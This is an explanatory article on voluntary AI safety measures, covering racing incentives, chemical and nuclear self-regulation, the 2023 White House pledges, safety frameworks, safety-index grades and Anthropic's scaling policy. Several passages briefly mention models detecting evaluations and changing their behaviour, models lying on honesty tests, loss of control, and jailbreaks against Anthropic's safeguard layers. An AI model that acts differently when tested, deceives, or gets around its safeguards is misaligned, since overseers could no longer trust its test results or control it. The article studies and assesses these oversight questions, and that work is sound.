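# Voluntary AI safety measures by developers, and the incentives that make companies adopt them

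## What voluntary safety measures are and why a company might adopt them

Voluntary AI safety measures are steps AI developers take to reduce the risks of their systems when no law requires them to. They became common from 2023, when companies building frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) began signing public commitments and publishing policies on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These measures are a form of self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, checks and enforces its own rules. Chemical makers and nuclear operators regulated themselves long before AI companies did, and their record gives some idea of when self-regulation works.

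"Voluntary safety" covers several kinds of measures that have little in common except that no law requires them. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise, such as the eight commitments that companies made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores those companies on the commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a team tests models in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and reports its findings to people higher up in the company. A tool is something that other developers can use. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, is a guard model, which checks another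 model's inputs and outputs and flags harmful content. An internal rule changes pay, authority or speech inside the company. Anthropic, for example, set up a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and gave it growing power over the company's direction.

Voluntary safety measures differ in how much they constrain a company. A company that breaks a pledge loses some reputation, if anyone notices. A safety framework is more precise, so outsiders can hold the company to its wording, but the company can change that wording. A released safety tool stays useful even if its maker loses interest in safety, but it doesn't limit what the maker does with its own models. An internal rule can constrain the people who decide whether to release a model, though outsiders seldom see whether it does.

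### The temptation to skip

Suppose two companies build competing models, and each decides whether to run a set of costly safety checks before release. The table gives one company's profit, with the rival's in brackets.

| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the checks | 10 (10) | 6 (12) |
| Company skips them | 12 (6) | 7 (7) |

If the rival keeps the checks, skipping them earns a company 12 instead of 10. If the rival skips them, skipping earns 7 instead of 6. Skipping therefore earns more whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both skip the checks and earn 7, when both could have earned 10 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies care about safety.

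A reward for keeping the checks can change which choice is better. If the rival is careful, a company that keeps the checks earns 10 plus the reward, which beats the 12 it would earn by dropping them when the reward is more than 2. If the rival is careless, the company earns 6 plus the reward, which beats the 7 it would earn by dropping them when the reward is more than 1. A reward above 2 therefore makes keeping the checks the better choice whatever the rival does. With a reward between 1 and 2, a company does better by being careful only if the other is careless, so the game settles with one careful company and one careless one. At a reward of 1.5, for example, the careful company earns 7.5 and the careless one earns 12.

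Companies can also have reason to keep the checks because they meet more than once. Suppose each keeps the checks for as long as the other does, and skips them for good after the first breach. A company that breaches then gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If it values next round's profit at a fraction *d* of this round's, keeping the checks is at least as profitable as skipping them when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2. This requires a *d* of at least 0.4, which is not demanding. But the threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the breach. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the required *d* rises to about 0.63.

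Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much more detailed model. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable when that risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can be stable, so two identical industries could behave differently. Pacing is harder to sustain if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

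The model also shows roughly how large the danger must be before restraint is in the firms' joint interest. Take two firms that are level with each other and with safety. If both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year with racing and by 10 per cent with keeping pace with safety, both do better by pacing only once racing carries an effective disaster risk of 10 per cent a year. This threshold is startlingly high because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they gave any weight to harm to other people, pacing would be easier to support.

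In other models, the incentive to move fast is even stronger. In the two-company race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from Domingos and Han, a safe company earns 1.0 a round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe company earns 2.4 and 2.0. A company therefore earns 1.4 more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies each earn more per round than two safe ones. The deterrent is a separate risk tied to how often a company has played unsafe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to move fast into impatience, the danger that a company imposes on others, and competition with rivals. A reward for safety has to outweigh all three combined.

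### Who might pay for safety

The two-company game leaves out where the reward comes from. In practice, someone has to provide it, and specifically to the careful company.

A company may adopt safety measures because its customers want them. A business that builds a product on another company's model loses sales if the model insults its users, so it has a reason to want a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain, with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally pushes these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for others.

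Customers pay mainly for safety measures that protect customers. When an AI system makes sexual images of people without their consent, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction: market pressure adds to the threat of lawsuits as a reason to prevent product accidents, but adds much less when a catastrophe would harm outsiders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could provide some of the missing incentive by charging careful companies less and refusing to cover careless ones.

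Investors can encourage or discourage voluntary safety measures. They may prefer a company that is unlikely to cause a scandal. But Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that extra safety work delays a release, which loses customers, and the company then risks losing the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model.

Staff can reward an employer for being careful by staying, or punish it for carelessness by leaving. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after a boardroom fight in late 2023. It is less clear whether such departures punish the company, and they may even reward it if the people who leave are the ones who would have slowed a release. Pay also influences individuals. An executive whose bonus shrinks after a security failure has a personal reason to keep security checks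 in place, even when the company would gain by skipping them.

A company might also adopt safety measures to forestall a law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists fear of costly regulation, alongside market demand, as a possible profit motive for safety. But if no law passes, every company is spared, including those that took no precautions. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry rather than only on the firm that failed. In the two-company game, such a benefit adds the same amount to a company's profit whether it keeps the checks or skips them, so the temptation to skip them doesn't change. The exception is a company so prominent that its own conduct could sway lawmakers, and frontier AI has a few such companies.

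### Responsible Care, the programme without sanctions

The US chemical industry provides a long-running and well-measured example of this motive. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990 after a series of accidents in the 1980s, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so in October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

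The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how large they should be. Members graded their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outside party had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a member but had never done so.

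*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. The test was possible because US factories had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987. The data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms over ten years. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

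Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, as were larger and better-known ones, which is what one would expect if membership shields firms from criticism. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly reductions in total emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half in the period, so a casual observer could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

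The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, and they warn that members may just have reported their emissions more fully. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked more closely at which firms choose to join, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants.

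Over the same years, however, membership seems to have reduced accidents by between 0.66 and 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible explanation is that members carried out the parts of the programme that were in their financial interest, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while a steady release mostly harms the neighbours.

The association later added outside verification and a way to discipline members that fell short. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reported early signs that these reforms had helped. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification, mandatory from 2005, had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and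 Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no significant effect on accidents either.

### INPO, and the regulator behind it

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Membership is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO continuously monitors operating data, visits plants, and shares what it learns with the other members, but it keeps its assessments of individual plants from the public. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls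 the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Operators accept INPO's oversight partly because it saves them money. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, and careful plants have fewer shutdowns. US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time when INPO began and more than 90 per cent three decades later, although INPO was not the only cause. Insurers also consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Operators have a direct stake in one another's conduct because, according to the newsletter aashishreddy, every licensed operator owes an extra premium after a major accident at any plant. They also fear that one accident could ruin the whole industry.

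INPO's members also face a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, describing the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A nuclear operator that skipped the checks would therefore lose far more than the 2 points in the example.

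However, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, or separate INPO's effect from the effects of the regulator and the fright all operators had in 1979.

### How far the comparisons carry

The comparison with the chemical industry may be too pessimistic about AI in one respect. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, so a company that lagged behind could go unnoticed, whereas Thomas expects an equivalent body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen. Each member would feel more of the shared damage and could watch the others more easily. But the comparison is too optimistic about how easily failure could be detected. King and Lenox could show that the chemical programme was failing only because the law required factories to count their emissions, and they remark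 that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody publishes a comparable count of harms for each AI model. Testing the models is an imperfect substitute because recent ones can detect that an evaluation is under way and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

The nuclear comparison has bigger flaws. Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that stopped for repairs was unlikely to lose its market to a faster rival. AI companies lack this protection, and no US statute gives an agency the kind of licensing power over their models that the NRC has over nuclear plants. Insurance would also be a weaker incentive. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government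 has to provide further coverage beyond that.

INPO is now dealing with companies that more closely resemble AI developers. Of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, many of them start-ups, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit, which is reasonable for firms that have not yet built their reactors. But newcomers with no experience of the benefits of shared inspection tend to notice its burdens first.

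The nuclear power industry created INPO after Three Mile Island, and the chemical industry created Responsible Care after Bhopal. AI companies have adopted their measures before any comparable disaster. This speaks well of their foresight, but it also means that public fear and anger, the strongest motive in the older cases, have not yet pushed them to act.

### Should companies write their own rules?

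The main argument for self-regulation is that companies know more than governments and can move faster. Thomas notes that rules written for one generation of models need heavy revision for the next, and that much of the relevant knowledge is secret or in the heads of insiders, whom governments struggle to hire. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary initiatives can apply AI firms' expertise and resources to new risks. Self-regulation also lets companies try different tests and safeguards and copy what works, whereas an early law may lock in an untested approach.

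These arguments are persuasive about who should draft the rules but much less so about who should enforce them. Thomas in fact uses them to argue for compulsory membership in a government-supervised industry body, modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator.

The main argument against self-regulation is that the company sets its own safety tests, grades them, and can change them when it is about to fail. Caputo described how this worked at OpenAI in 2024. The team that tested models for dangerous abilities reported to an internal safety group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leadership and the board. The board could overrule the leadership. But the chief executive appointed the safety group's members after consulting the board, and nothing in OpenAI's framework protected them from removal. The board therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for the information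 it needed to keep the chief executive in check.

Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, ranging from those for software that advises judges on sentencing to frontier developers' own commitments. The developers' commitments have the weakest institutional design in this comparison, though they are also the rules in operation for the most capable systems. The comparison rests on one analyst's ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved, describing the evidence on how well voluntary measures work over the long term as limited.

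Companies could answer part of the objection with internal changes. Caputo suggests that the board should approve appointments to the safety group, that the group's members should be protected from dismissal, and that its funding should not depend on the company's growth. Caputo still thinks outside regulation is necessary, and OpenAI's experience supports that view. Its board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Within days, the company agreed to reinstate Altman and replace most of the directors who had dismissed him.

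## The White House pledges of 2023 and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which is only a few pages long. The companies promised to:

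1. test their models by red-teaming (trying to make them fail or cause harm), using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and dishonest staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images came from AI;
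6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short, and how people should and shouldn't use it;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 with no red-teaming and still meet the commitments. This scope would have required very little of companies like Palantir, which did not build frontier models. When the September group joined, the White House reworded the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

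The pledges had no end date. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the wording does not specify whether state or foreign laws would count. The White House called the pledges only a first step towards binding rules. Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges stayed in place.

It is hard to tell how much the companies gave up by signing. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the companies would have red-teamed their models anyway, and that the pledge didn't specify what the testing should involve or who should do it. Companies also had commercial reasons to protect their model weights and to build AI for medicine.

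### Scoring the signatories

The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept their pledges. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked this themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledge's wording. They then collected what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed.

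Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned one point if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute this high rate of disagreement mainly to the vague wording of the pledges and to uneven documentation.

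The fourth commitment, on rewards for reporting flaws, shows how the scoring worked. Many software companies run a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding security holes. Under one indicator, a company earned a point for extending an existing bounty to its AI systems. OpenAI earned it because its bounty covers problems with its models, and Adobe earned it because it had added its image generator, Firefly, to its bounty. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence of compliance, but its documents didn't show that the bounty covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

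Under a second indicator, companies earned a point for setting up a bounty, contest or prize specifically for AI. OpenAI earned this point too, but Adobe did not and so scored 50 per cent on the commitment. This seems harsh, because the pledge let companies either create a new bounty or extend an old one. On that reading, Adobe kept its promise in full, as did Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which also earned one point out of two. Half of the 16 companies would then have kept the fourth commitment, whereas the study's average score for it is 34.4 per cent.

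The average score across all 30 indicators was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Eight companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave each of them all four points for the commitment to mark such content. Those 32 points were one in eight of all points awarded. The average falls to 50 per cent if those four indicators are left out for the eight companies.

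The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. Signing early probably didn't make a company more careful. Inflection was among the first seven and scored only 36.7 per cent. The other six averaged 74.4 per cent, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gap between members and the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better, which would mean the pledge partly described what those companies were already doing.

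The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The best performers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned only two of the three available points. The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, because its detailed scores include full marks for Palantir by default, as it doesn't develop frontier models. The 17 per cent figure counts Palantir as zero.

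### Whether the scores measure conduct

A company can keep a promise without telling anyone, so the study may have measured companies' openness more than their compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything.

The result for model weights is the most doubtful, because the low scores may well reflect secrecy more than neglect. A stolen model could cost its owner a fortune, and a detailed account of the defences might help the thief. But the points didn't require much detail. Anthropic earned one by indicating in its security standard that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI earned one by describing the service that controls which staff can reach sensitive material, including weights. Other companies could have disclosed as much without revealing much about their defences.

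The sixth commitment is a fairer test because companies explicitly promised to publish information. They earned 64 per cent of the points for it on average, so they left out about a third of what they had agreed to make public. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers such as biological weapons. This is what one would expect if companies mostly kept the parts of the pledge that helped them sell their products.

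The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They used only the companies' own documents, not leaks or press reports, so a company could have scored full marks for an excellent policy that it published but did not follow.

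The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and no group of companies that hadn't signed. Nobody has compared signers of the White House pledges with non-signers, as King and Lenox did with members and non-members of the chemical industry's programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, fit each company's role, and require companies to report publicly, for example after six months, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

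### From promises to frameworks

Some people interviewed for the news outlet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still thought the pledges were a good first step, because policymakers could see a prototype of a policy in action. In May 2024, 16 companies signed another set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

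In Seoul, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its protections. Under the White House pledge, companies had agreed to test for dangers but not to say what they would do if they found any.

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published a framework by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither, although they and Z.ai had signed a set of Chinese safety commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies across the industry that published or updated a framework in 2025.

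Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) covers misuse, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers the dangers of models that could automate AI research or act against their developers' intentions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised how it matches dangers to levels of security, but could not tell who at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

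In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of symbolic reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for a week while Google cited evaluations of an older one.

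Meta published version 2 of its framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, works out how someone or something could cause it, and looks for the model abilities and tendencies that would make that possible. It also compares each planned model with similar existing ones to anticipate which tests and safeguards it will need. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the threat analysis strong but criticised Meta for giving its board no power over releases and for not disclosing its thresholds, which means outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed them.

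xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and it sets an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, although the model had scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

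The xAI breach was easy to spot because the rule set a numerical threshold. If xAI had promised only to avoid "unacceptable dishonesty", it could have released the same model and claimed to have kept its promise. A company that sets precise thresholds therefore risks embarrassment that it could avoid with vague ones, which may be one reason why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found so few numerical thresholds in 2026.

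The same reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the frameworks now let a company relax its precautions if competitors don't take similar ones, and the reviewers expect this to encourage a race to the bottom. A conditional promise can keep both sides careful through the threat of retaliation, as in the repeated two-company game. But a company that decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless can easily find an excuse to relax its own precautions.

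Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies still write the frameworks themselves, and Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under the Californian law at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

### Grades as an incentive

Public grades are an attempt to make reputation matter more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence ran up to 3 June and came from public documents, press reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts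 then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A, but each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

The table compares the results with the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

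| Company | Signed at Seoul | Own framework | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− | 0.87 | – |
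| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | 0.33 | – |

No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Like Wang and colleagues, the institute depends heavily on what companies disclose, and it cannot verify their claims. But it also considers test results and reported incidents, so a good policy can't fully make up for bad conduct. xAI got an F for current harms after its chatbot, Grok, reportedly produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

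The choice of experts matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul, since a company that releases its weights can still write down which dangers it tests for.

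### Do grades change what companies do?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He also noted that more than half of the companies had answered it, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. But Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success, and answering a survey takes little effort and counts towards a company's grade for information sharing. The replies suggest that some companies care about their grades, but they aren't evidence that those companies run their models differently. xAI, whose grade was already poor, stopped answering in 2026.

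Meta is the most promising case. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and it published its more detailed framework in between. A bad grade may have pushed Meta to improve, but the timing fits other explanations just as well, since the Future of Life Institute itself observes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe.

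Anthropic's result is evidence against a strong effect. One reviewer thought that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, and its overall score was almost the same as a year earlier. The institute's grading method makes such an outcome likely, because the overall score averages six areas and a company that loses a full letter grade for its framework loses only about 0.17 points overall. If breaking the promise saves months of delay, that loss is small compared with the benefit.

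The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, puts more pressure on individual promises because a company can't offset an entry there with good marks for something else. It records changes to companies' safety policies and cases in which a company seems to have broken its own rules. In the Deep Think case, the Midas Project got Google to explain itself and to state that it had run further evaluations, but there is no sign that the project's questions changed the release.

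xAI's next moves are harder to interpret. After Grok Code Fast 1, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on the honesty test, just inside the limit. Perhaps the criticism made xAI take its limit more seriously. It could also have adjusted the model until it barely passed, or simply been lucky. One result so close to the line can't settle the matter.

Grades may influence companies more through the people who use them than through embarrassment alone. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that scored technology companies on users' rights. Kogen concluded from internal documents and interviews with companies and campaign groups that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. Customers could apply similar pressure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the AI grades for comparing how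 suppliers govern themselves, but warns that they don't certify any particular product as safe. The grades would become a real incentive for an AI company once it started losing contracts because of a low one.

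## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 to the training delay of 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after it signed the White House pledges and eight months before companies at the Seoul summit agreed to write their own frameworks. In the early versions, Anthropic made a demanding promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards against that model's dangers. The company withdrew this promise in February 2026, but it still delayed the training of its next model nine months later.

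### How the early versions worked

Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 it placed its models at ASL-2, the level for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little more help than a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off detailing the higher levels until it was closer to needing them.

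The policy tied these levels to capability thresholds. One threshold, in its later wording, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tested its models at intervals to see how close they were to the thresholds. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to hold the model back, and if necessary stop training, until the stronger safeguards were in place.

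A model can improve between tests, so the first version of the policy called for tests every three months and a safety margin. The margin had to be wide enough that a model would stay below the threshold even if its effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew sixfold.

Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company followed these rules in the first year. Anthropic admitted four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late. Staff replaced some of the tasks in the autonomy test without first updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic also had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It thought that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. This is easy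 to accept for the three-day delay but harder for the missing techniques, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can fail to show that the model has crossed a threshold.

Version 2.0, published with the review, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company made these changes because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and because nobody could yet calculate a precise margin with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but both changes also relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just failed to meet. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company built models at the current one.

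### The safeguards of May 2025

The biological weapons threshold was the first to trigger stronger safeguards. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though the company had not established that it did. Under version 2.0, this uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3, since Anthropic could keep the weaker safeguards only if it made the case that a model was well short of a threshold.

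Anthropic had described its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. Protection against misuse would have four layers:

- access controls, which let Anthropic adjust the safeguards for users it had vetted;
- classifiers, a kind of guard model, which check requests and answers as the model produces them and can block an answer partway through;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
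- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

A separate security standard covered theft of the model weights. The plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed this security standard. Version 2.2 did not require the company to be able to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, while the previous version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few capable employees. This is a coherent argument about amateurs and biological weapons, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the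 standard took effect.

The May 2025 case is still the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company committed to specific protections, built them, and switched them on while the evidence was still unclear. The burden was moderate, though, because the new filters concerned a narrow range of requests that few paying customers make. And since the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could release the model without having to decide whether to keep its promise to pause.

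### What version 3.0 removed and added

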